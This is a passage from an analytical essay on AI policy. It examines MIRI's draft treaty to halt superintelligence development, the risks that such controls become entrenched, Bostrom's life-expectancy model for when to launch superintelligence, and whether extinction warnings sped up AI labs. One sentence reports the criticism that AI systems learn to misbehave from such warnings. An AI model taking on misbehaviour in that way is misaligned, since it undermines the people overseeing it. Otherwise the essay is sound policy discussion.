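MIRI's researchers also reject licensing, but Howard's objection still applies to the exceptions they would allow. An international body could authorise larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars. Eventually there might be a single, globally monitored project to develop more advanced AI, and the people running it would have a power nobody else was allowed to acquire.

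Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, or attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, and would rather make society more resilient. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they observe that the adoption of AI in high-stakes work lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If AI spreads that slowly, people have time to find faults and adapt without emergency powers. This is less reassuring about the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which could begin in a developer's own data centre before the AI had been sold to anyone.

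### What MIRI's draft agreement would require

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains actual rules to check these worries against. Its limits depend mostly on how many chips a person has, measured in H100s, and how many operations are used in training. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

| Who | What would change |
|---|---|
| Someone who uses a chatbot | Could keep using existing models, which would run in monitored data centres |
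| A hobbyist with no more than 16 H100s | Could keep them at home and train models below 10^22 FLOP without permission |
| A university with more than 16 H100s | Would have to declare them, keep them in a monitored facility and accept inspections |
| A company training a model between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Would have to hand over its code, give access to its data and use only approved methods |
| A researcher improving general-purpose AI | Might have to stop, and could face interviews, penalties and checks on where she works |
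| A researcher building AI for medical diagnosis | Could continue, unless the work also made AI more capable in general |

The rules for data centres are strict. Every country would have 120 days to find and register its larger chip clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a company's calculations to check that it had described them honestly. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run in writing, so either country could stop a company in the other from training a model.

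Most people would never meet an inspector under the rules Scher and colleagues propose. The rules can be this narrow because a few companies dominate the production of AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors they use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes a machine needed to produce those processors. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips is also hard to hide, because it uses as much electricity as a small city.

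Scher and colleagues think it may be quite difficult to find a cluster with fewer than 100 chips. Satellites can't help find clusters that small, so governments would rely on sales records, informants and sting operations in which officials pose as chip dealers. Although the articles set a deadline of 120 days, an appendix allows two years for finding the smallest clusters. Smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, according to the draft. Anyone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place could reach the prohibited level of training in under three hours.

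The research rules would affect far fewer people than a general surveillance system, but those people would notice them. Countries would have to prevent anyone from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical researchers, leading AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. A government could easily interview the 5,000 researchers, but if it began to worry about talented outsiders, it might have to watch the larger groups too.

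### How cheaper training would widen the net

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, officials would have to lower a limit of 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years to keep the most capable model that people could train in secret from improving.

More generally, if the operations needed fall by a factor of *g* each year, the limit after *t* years has to be 16 / *g*^*t* H100s. It reaches *c* H100s when

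*t* = ln(16 / *c*) / ln *g*

The table applies this formula to a single H100 and to an imaginary home graphics card with a tenth of an H100's power.

| Yearly fall in the operations needed | Years until the limit is one H100 | Years until the limit is one home graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Factor of 1.3 | 11 | 19 |
| Factor of 1.1 | 29 | 53 |

This calculation assumes that home computers don't improve, which makes it too optimistic. It also assumes that officials would try to hold AI ability exactly constant, although they might accept some progress if small models remained harmless. But it shows why the draft restricts research. A twenty-year halt could leave home graphics cards unrestricted only if researchers, including those working in secret, improved training efficiency by a factor of less than about 1.29 a year. For the eighty years that Yudkowsky and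 Soares say might be enough, the factor would have to stay below about 1.07.

Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold. One invention like that would reduce a safe limit of 16 H100s to just over two. Other approaches to AI might need very little computation from the start.

Governments can therefore leave ordinary computer owners alone only if they are strict with researchers. Scher and colleagues oppose monitoring home computers, which they doubt is possible and think would be wrong regardless. But if some research got past the ban, governments would have to choose between monitoring home computers anyway and admitting that the treaty no longer worked. A government that believed extinction was at stake would be under great pressure to try the monitoring.

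Using AI could raise the same problem as training it. The draft concentrates on stopping people from creating new models, partly because the models of August 2025 didn't clearly seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. If companies build a model that can, stopping further training won't be enough, and somebody will have to check what people ask it to do. Companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons. A treaty that extended such checks to AI research would affect ordinary users much more than a register of chips would. Such a treaty becomes more likely the longer governments wait, because models keep improving.

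### Who could end the agreement

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt, including years of success in alignment research and strong protection against misuse. World leaders might also require a solution to the concentration of power. But these conditions appear only in the discussion around the draft agreement. Its articles give it "unlimited duration" and include no test for when it should end.

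Changing the agreement would require the consent of every member of an Executive Council, which at first would have only two members, the United States and China. The council would have to invite other countries to a review conference every three years, and they could suggest amendments, but it could ignore their suggestions and amend the agreement without their consent. A strict limit would therefore stay in place unless both the United States and China wanted to relax it. Scher and colleagues regard this as protection against short-term pressure. It would also keep in place a limit that no longer made sense, if one of the two governments benefited from it.

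Tightening the rules in an emergency would be easier. The director-general of the agreement's technical body could immediately change the limits on training, chips and research if delay would be a security risk. The change would last thirty days and would need the council's approval to continue.

Any country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still enforce the ban after it left, by sabotaging or bombing its data centres if it tried to build a superintelligence. They could do the same to a country that had never joined. The draft forbids them to use such an attack as an excuse for conquest or a change of government, and requires them to stop once the threat is over.

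These controls would not create a world government, because the draft gives the technical body no army of its own and countries would enforce the rules at home through their own police. Domestic enforcement protects people in countries with independent courts, but it does little for a researcher in a dictatorship, whose government could accuse her of prohibited research when it really objected to her politics. Foreign inspectors would be looking for hidden chips and would have no particular reason to help her.

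Treaties tend to be less durable than they look. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban most of their intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Scher and colleagues worry more that their proposed agreement would collapse than that it would last too long. Either could happen, and the worst combination would be for the treaty to collapse while each government kept the powers it had gained over its own people.

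### Whether emergency powers last

Governments have often kept emergency powers for much longer than the emergency seemed to require. Egypt's emergency law was in force from the assassination of President Sadat in 1981 until 2012. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 because of the war and kept them until 1952, by which time the police were routinely asking to see them. France's state of emergency after the 2015 Paris attacks lasted two years, but by the time it ended, parliament had written several of the powers into ordinary law.

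A response to a real danger can still be a mistake. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post about AI safety, points out that there were many Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy era, and that the National Security Agency was tracking real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed its surveillance. The post argues that, in hindsight, the tradeoff wasn't worth it, and that trying to achieve perfect safety from AI would likewise "cost us our liberty". So even if campaigners are right about extinction, they still have to show that a particular control's benefits outweigh its harms.

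During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments closed schools, banned gatherings and ordered billions of people to stay at home, and nearly all of them later dropped those rules. Critics worry most about Hungary, where in March 2020 parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no fixed end date. Parliament withdrew that power in June, but the government kept using other emergency powers, and in 2022 it declared a new emergency because of the war in Ukraine.

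These cases show that emergency powers can persist, but not how often they do. People remember the emergencies that dragged on more readily than the floods and strikes after which life returned to normal. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to follow every emergency in many countries and check what happened to each power separately. They would also need to compare those countries with similar ones that declared no emergency. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether an emergency caused a lasting increase in power, because leaders who already want more power may be quicker to declare one.

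AI controls are more likely to last than COVID lockdowns for two reasons. First, everyone could see when COVID deaths fell, but if no catastrophe followed a ban on superintelligence, people couldn't tell whether the ban had worked or the danger had never existed. Second, lockdowns made almost everyone's life worse, so voters wanted them to end, whereas few voters would ever notice a register of data centres. Most Americans have probably never heard of the national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979, which the United States has renewed every year since.

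That example also shows that a power can last for decades without turning a country into a dictatorship. Carter's emergency lets presidents freeze Iranian assets, whereas Egypt's law let the police hold people without trial. The draft agreement is closer to Carter's emergency for a company that owns chips, but it could be closer to Egypt's law for a researcher, depending on how her country punished prohibited work.

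### What nuclear inspection shows

Nuclear inspection is the best example of a control that has lasted without spreading into ordinary life. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities. According to agency figures quoted by Scher and colleagues, it has over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals on material and equipment. Hardly anyone outside the industry has to think about these inspections, and they are an implausible cause of any country's slide into tyranny.

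Restrictions on nuclear knowledge have lasted too. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. But research controls don't always last, particularly when businesses badly want the technology. The United States stopped treating most encryption as a weapon in 1996, after decades of restricting it.

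AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that weaken the comparison. AI development gets three times easier every year, unlike uranium enrichment. Chips also have far more uses than enriched uranium, and many more people want them. Most importantly, the nuclear system has survived several failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, left and built one. Other governments disliked this but tolerated it, and did not respond by searching laboratories worldwide.

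Scher and colleagues think the world couldn't survive even one such failure with superintelligence. Suppose an inspection system has a 1 per cent chance each year of missing a successful secret project. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one miss is about 39 per cent. With nuclear weapons, a miss might mean one more nuclear power. If a miss meant human extinction, governments would want a much lower yearly risk, and might accept much more intrusive inspections to get it. Keeping the fifty-year risk below 1 per cent would require a yearly risk of about 0.02 per cent. The record of nuclear inspection therefore shows that a long-lasting system can stay narrow, but not that a nearly perfect one can.

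Enforcement has not always been peaceful either. The draft's own precedents include a computer virus that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In most countries the system has meant a few inspectors at a power station, but it has also brought sanctions and war to people in Iran and Iraq.

### Stopping the supply of chips

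A more drastic measure, which might require less surveillance, would be to stop making advanced AI chips. The computer scientist David Krueger suggests that this would be the most robust way to stop the race to superintelligence. He also wants governments, above all those of the United States and China, to enforce international limits on what AI can do. Krueger helped to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute and now runs Evitable, an organisation that wants to end the race. He considers human extinction "more likely than not", according to *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Henri Mattila's introduction to an interview with him.

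A ban on producing AI chips would answer part of the power-grab charge. The chips typically last only a few years, so if factories stopped making them, there would gradually be fewer to find and inspect. Officials would need to watch a small number of factories and could worry less about thousands of data centres. Scher and colleagues considered a similar ban and agreed that it would reduce the risk of chips going missing, but they preferred to let production continue so that people could keep benefiting from existing AI. A ban would do more economic harm than their approach, though it would probably restrict civil liberties less. It would still give governments authority over an important industry, and it would not prevent the use of a new AI method that worked on ordinary computers.

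### Whether an unrestrained race would be worse

The strongest reply to the charge of authoritarianism is that doing nothing could lead to something worse. Scher and colleagues concede that people could abuse centralised computing, monitored training and lists of researchers. But they expect that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with very little to stop them from keeping that control forever. Governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and spy on a large scale, so the agreement would add less to their power than it might seem.

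This reply is in tension with the rest of MIRI's case, because a superintelligence gives its owners power only if it obeys them, which MIRI's researchers don't expect. If successful alignment would give the winner of the race a 20 per cent chance of establishing a permanent dictatorship, then an 80 per cent chance of alignment means a 16 per cent risk of dictatorship. With only a 10 per cent chance of alignment, that risk falls to 2 per cent and most of the danger is extinction. The reply therefore works best against critics who think alignment will probably succeed, who are often the same people who call a ban tyrannical. On their assumptions, a race could easily produce a worse tyranny than a ban would.

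A ban would also prevent the development of some tools that a permanent regime would need. The near-permanent regime that Finnveden and his co-authors describe depends on AGI. As long as the ban held, a dictator would still need human officials, who could turn against him. He could use existing AI to read messages and recognise faces, and that might keep him in power for a long time. But his regime would be more like the tyrannies that have eventually fallen than like the near-permanent one.

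That protection lasts only until somebody builds an AGI, either by breaking the ban or by waiting for it to end. The governments that ran the inspections would know where the chips were and who understood how to use them, so they would be best placed to build one first. In a race, several companies and countries might reach AGI at about the same time, and none of them might be able to dominate the others. A ban carries less risk of domination than a race if one competitor would otherwise get far ahead, or if the governments in charge of the ban can stop each other from cheating. It carries more risk if those governments agree to share AGI among themselves and keep everyone else out.

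## The cost of never building superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence could lock in a bad future even if no dictator ever exploited it. If the ban never ended, people might go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. Technology optimists fear this loss most. It could amount to permanent stagnation, which Bostrom lists as an existential risk.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case that delay is harmful. Bostrom argues that even a high risk of extinction may be worth taking for the sake of people alive today. This surprised some readers, because his earlier work did much to make existential risk a subject of study.

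### Surgery or Russian roulette

Opponents of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, which anyone can safely refuse to play. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will probably die within months without it. He thinks everyone is in a similar position. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and the rest of us will die within decades.

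The comparison depends on whose interests count. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts people who may never be born. Bostrom measures people's interests by how long they live and how good their lives are, and leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

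His simplest model has two options, to launch a superintelligence now or never to launch one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

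(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The general formula uses the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, *m*₀ and *m*₁, and the quality of life before and after, *q*₀ and *q*₁. Launching is worthwhile if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

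| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

### How long to wait

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long it would be worth waiting for safety research to make a launch less dangerous. Suppose the risk starts at *p*₀ and research removes a fixed fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the risk after *t* years is *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*). The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

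*t* = (1 / *r*) × ln( *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) )

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number.

It follows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), whatever the initial risk. If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, this threshold is about 19 per cent. Another year of research would then cut the risk by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and most of them would otherwise have survived the launch and lived for centuries, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

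| Risk removed each year | Launch when the risk falls to | Delay if it starts at 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The delays match those in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* except for the 31-year delay, which the published table lists as 14.3, apparently by mistake. Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because fast progress soon finishes the safety work, while very slow progress means that people who wait lose years of life and gain little safety. Long delays make sense only if the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow rate.

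All these figures give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year now. If people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, a year of life 23 years away counts about half as much as this one. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years and the 40 years about 18, so the limit in the simplest model drops from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. The 97 per cent figure depends on people valuing a year of life 1,200 years away as much as next year, which very few seem to do. Discounting also lengthens the best delay, which rises from nothing to 29 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year.

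Bostrom also adjusts the model for quality of life and risk aversion. If life after a launch would be much better as well as longer, impatient people want it sooner, so discounting can shorten the delay instead of lengthening it. Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. When he accounts for this using a typical estimate from health economics, most delays grow, though usually not by much.

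These averages don't show that age groups have conflicting interests. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, then by the simplest timing formula someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom says the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay.

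### Fast development and a short pause

The rate of safety progress might change once an AGI exists. Researchers can study only weaker systems until then, but afterwards they could test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In some of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent at first, then 25, 5 and finally 2 per cent.

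As a rough illustration, suppose the risk is 20 per cent when AGI arrives. Four months at the fastest rate would reduce it to about 13 per cent, and a year at the next rate to about 10. A further year at 5 per cent would remove only half a percentage point, and about 2.5 per cent of people would die while waiting. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a more realistic version, researchers don't know the risk but keep testing for it. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

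The plan depends on someone being able to pause development once AGI is built. A company that had just built an AGI would have strong commercial reasons to use it, and its government might have military ones. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart. If they hurried to AGI and then couldn't agree to pause, people would face the 20 per cent risk without the safety gains that were supposed to justify the hurry.

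He also lists ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire:

- It comes too early, and people who think it was pointless refuse to pause when it would help.
- Development moves to secret programmes or to less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security shifts AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends.
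- The economy shrinks, and people fight harder over what is left.
- Governments build a strong system of control to enforce the pause, and the world becomes more totalitarian.

He gives no probabilities for any of these, and they don't all apply to the same pause. MIRI's draft agreement restricts research as well as training, which should make any leap when the pause ends smaller, but it needs more enforcement. A voluntary pause by the leading company needs little enforcement, but its rivals would soon catch up. The list is a good argument against careless pauses, but it doesn't show that a careful pause would be worse than racing.

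### What the life-expectancy sums leave out

In his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for a reckless policy in a way that lets him deny it by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom's paper gives some support to both men. Its title restricts it to "existing people", and Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he follows that disclaimer with his advice about the harbour, and he calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding "on a person-affecting view".

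Häggström also objects that most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. He cares about future generations, for example, and the calculation leaves out that preference even though he is alive now. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but thinks it roughly cancels out, since the young care about their parents and the old about their grandchildren.

Häggström's strongest point is about consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have an operation, but whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Someone who shares Bostrom's view could reply that a ban also needs consent, because old and sick people who would have taken the risk may die as a result of it. That seems right,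 but the two cases aren't equal. Most people think it is worse to do something that may kill a person than to leave her in a danger she already faces.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk *x* could stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. Under the simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people with certainty if the other 3 per cent got 1,400-year lives. The commenter who pointed this out thinks nearly everyone would find that bargain horrifying, and adds that Bostrom's gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the surviving 3 per cent could have descendants, while nobody would be left if the gamble went wrong.

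Bostrom answered that he never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and it leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. He also said that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that such killing would make the lives of the survivors and the dead extremely unequal.

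The commenter replied that the timing models have the same problem with less extreme numbers. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. That gives people an average of 774 more years, but waiting a few decades would remove most of the danger. If people were willing to give up only a tenth of those 774 years for the sake of their descendants, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to about 16 per cent.

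Several readers complained that Bostrom hardly considers how people might live longer without superintelligence. He says that an effective treatment for ageing would make a much longer delay worthwhile, and he models a sharp fall in death rates, but he never estimates how likely that is. If the risk of a launch starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 8 months when people have an average of 40 years left to live, and about 10 years if ordinary medicine raises that average to 120. In the comments, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said progress had been slow and offered no numbers. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which he took as another reason to pause late.

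The models also leave out a future worse than death. A superintelligence that obeyed a cruel dictator could keep his subjects alive for 1,400 years, and Bostrom's formula would count those years as a benefit unless its value for quality of life after a launch were lowered. Suppose a launch that humanity survives has a 20 per cent chance of leading to such a regime, and each year under it is as bad as a year of ordinary life is good. The average quality of life after a launch is then 0.6 times its present level. The highest acceptable risk of extinction falls only from 97 to 95 per cent without discounting, but from 44 to 7 per cent with discounting at 3 per cent. People who worry about lock-in therefore have a reason to be wary of an early launch even if they care only about those now alive.

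Bostrom told commenters that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, but that it might be part of a sensible mixture of views, and that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people centuries away. One critic replied with a hypothetical in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives a long and happy life. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, yet it counts as no loss in Bostrom's calculation. Spending habits show that people give future generations less weight than themselves, but not that they give them no weight.

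### How the answer changes if future people count

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the classic argument for patience: from an impersonal point of view, even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it reduces existential risk. If civilisation could last for a billion years and each year were equally valuable, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10 million years.

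On this view, the deaths of individuals during a delay matter much less, because other people take their places. The main danger of waiting is that something else might ruin the future first. If the yearly chance of that is *h*, and research reduces the AI risk by *r* = 10 per cent each year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to *h* / (*h* + *r*). The next table assumes that the AI risk starts at 20 per cent and that a successful launch ends the other dangers.

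| What people lose by waiting | Yearly chance | Launch when the AI risk falls to | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own lives, on Bostrom's 2026 assumptions | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| The whole future, if another disaster destroys civilisation | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| The whole future, if another disaster destroys civilisation or the ban becomes permanent | 1.1% | 9.5% | 7 years |

The chances in the last two rows are invented, but they show that someone who cares only about the far future should still worry about a permanent ban. A 1 per cent chance each year that the ban becomes permanent cuts the best delay from 29 years to 7. The last row also assumes that a permanent ban would destroy all of the future's value. If half of that value remained, the best delay would be about 13 years.

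The loss from never building superintelligence depends partly on how good the future can get. A world without superintelligence could still cure diseases, end poverty and perhaps settle other planets, only more slowly. If such a world is close to the best possible future, a permanent ban would sacrifice little.

### What could make a moratorium permanent

Bostrom thinks the risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading company slows down to take extra precautions, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. He thinks it is more likely to outlive its purpose if it results from a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A tightly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk, because development could not continue anywhere.

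Governments might also extend a ban repeatedly without deciding to make it permanent. Bostrom compares this to someone who means to go swimming but can't face the cold water. At each deadline, the danger of launching feels immediate and the benefits far away, so officials wait a little longer. Leaders who are fairly young and healthy may also have good personal reasons to wait, and by the time they are old, younger people will have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this if several countries or companies could build a superintelligence, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body that can set the date as it likes.

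Sensible decisions could even make a ban permanent. If safety research stalled while the risk was still 50 per cent, someone who discounted the future at 3 per cent would never want to launch superintelligence, assuming it would make life longer but no better. A ban on AI research might cause safety research to stall, because the most useful work may need more capable systems than the ban allows. MIRI's researchers want alignment research to continue during their proposed halt, but people would then have to solve alignment without building the systems they are trying to make safe.

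### Whether a ban that can be repealed is lock-in

Supporters of a ban can answer that a later generation could repeal it if it turned out to be a mistake, while nobody can undo extinction. This is a strong argument, but the possibility of repeal isn't enough to prevent lock-in. The risk depends on how likely repeal is and whether it becomes less likely with time.

Suppose a ban on superintelligence has a 2 per cent chance of being repealed each year. It then has about a 20 per cent chance of lasting 80 years and less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting 200, which makes it a long delay but hardly a lock-in. Suppose instead that the chance of repeal starts at 2 per cent but falls by a twentieth of its value each year, as researchers retire and people grow up thinking of superintelligence as unthinkable. The ban then has about a two in three chance of never ending, even though it was just as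 easy to repeal in its first year.

Some past restrictions on technology were eased quickly, while others lasted for decades. In 1974 biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, and the following year they agreed on safety rules that let most of the work go ahead. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force fifty years later. Few people demanded its repeal, since most had never flown on a supersonic plane and didn't know what they were missing. A ban on superintelligence could last for the same reason, although the prospect of a cure for ageing would probably attract more campaigners than faster flights did.

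Several pressures would work against a permanent ban on superintelligence. Cheaper training would make the ban harder to enforce, patients would ask for treatments that superintelligence might make possible, and any government that thought it could control a superintelligence would be tempted to build one. Over centuries, it seems quite likely that one of these pressures would end the ban. Several of them would end it through cheating or collapse, when nobody was ready, so the ban may be unlikely to end safely.

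Repeal also comes too late for anyone who dies while the ban is in force. A seventy-year-old woman who might live for centuries if superintelligence were built in time can reasonably want a shorter ban than her granddaughter does, even if they agree about every risk.

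## Whether the warnings speed up AI and concentrate power

Warnings that AI could cause extinction can have effects even if governments never adopt the bans that campaigners propose. Critics say these warnings have inspired people to found AI companies, encouraged governments to race to develop AI, and drawn attention away from the harm AI already does. A newer criticism is that AI systems learn how to misbehave from such warnings. If the critics are right, campaigners could raise the risk of extinction or help a few people gain lasting power.

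### How people who feared AI helped to found the laboratories

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, blames the campaigners for the companies they now oppose. He studies industrial economics at Bismarck Analysis, a research firm, and sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. In his view, campaigners persuaded ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and would be immensely powerful, and some of those people set out to build it. By his account, the campaigners and their donors had a hand in starting three of the leading companies:

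- DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the movement, also invested early.
- Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised, and months later they helped to found OpenAI. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy joined its board.
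- In 2021 Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario left OpenAI to found Anthropic, giving ideas about alignment as their reason. Anthropic soon received $500 million from FTX, the company of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then the second-largest donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

Landau-Taylor adds that effective altruist leaders invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences from 2015 to 2022. He also remembers asking a couple of leading figures in 2013, including the head of MIRI at the time, whether raising the alarm might inspire people to build the AI they were being warned about. He says both thought it might, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk.

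The account of that conversation relies on his memory, but Sam Altman has confirmed part of the wider story. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a critic, but he was in a position to know. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought somebody other than Google should develop it first.

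So people who worried about AI supplied money, contacts and researchers to the companies. It is harder to tell whether the worry itself persuaded anyone. An investor who heard that AI would be enormously powerful and might kill everyone could have acted on the first claim and ignored the second.

### What would have happened without the warnings

AI would have advanced even without the warnings. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto, including Sutskever, showed that a large neural network could recognise images far better than earlier programs, and Google hired them the next year. Google's own researchers invented the transformer in 2017. Neither breakthrough seems to have depended on anyone's fear of extinction. Without the warnings, today's systems might have arrived a few years later, though nobody has a good way to estimate how many.

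The warnings also helped to create the field of AI safety, so a fair accounting has to include both effects. Landau-Taylor counts the years lost to faster AI development but says little about the years of safety work gained. Whether researchers have more time overall depends on which the warnings brought forward more, superintelligence or serious work on safety. Suppose they brought superintelligence three years closer and safety work forward by eight years. Researchers then have five more years to work on the problem. If their work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, those five years reduce a 50 per cent risk to about 30 per cent. If the numbers are the other way round, researchers lose five years, and a risk that would have been about 30 per cent is 50 per cent instead.

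The warnings could have opposite effects on the risk of extinction and the concentration of power. If nobody had founded OpenAI or Anthropic, Google might have led the field without a close rival. It could then have taken more time over safety, but its managers would also have had a better chance of controlling a superintelligence alone. More companies mean a faster race and probably a smaller chance that any one of them dominates. Altman's email suggests that preventing such dominance was part of the reason for founding OpenAI, though an ambitious founder would have reason to say this even if it weren't true.

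Landau-Taylor's criticism is strongest as a claim that the campaigners failed by their own standards. He doesn't expect superintelligence soon, so he has no particular reason to regret the acceleration. He writes that if he did expect it soon, he would want it even sooner, before American institutions decay further.

His history is also better evidence about past warnings than about future ones. In 2010 a few investors who took superintelligence seriously could make a large difference, because hardly anyone else did. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic's leaked prospectus included both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning to investors that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity. Investors who read it don't need campaigners to tell them that AI might be powerful.

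### Whether a frightened government would build instead of ban

Governments may still be open to persuasion, but Landau-Taylor thinks campaigners are about to repeat their mistake with them. He predicts that if the United States government comes to believe that AI is the key to the future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, it will organise and fund research with military aims, as he says it has done with every important new technology for a hundred years, rather than regulate AI to a halt. Many of the same researchers would move to military laboratories and keep talking about safety.

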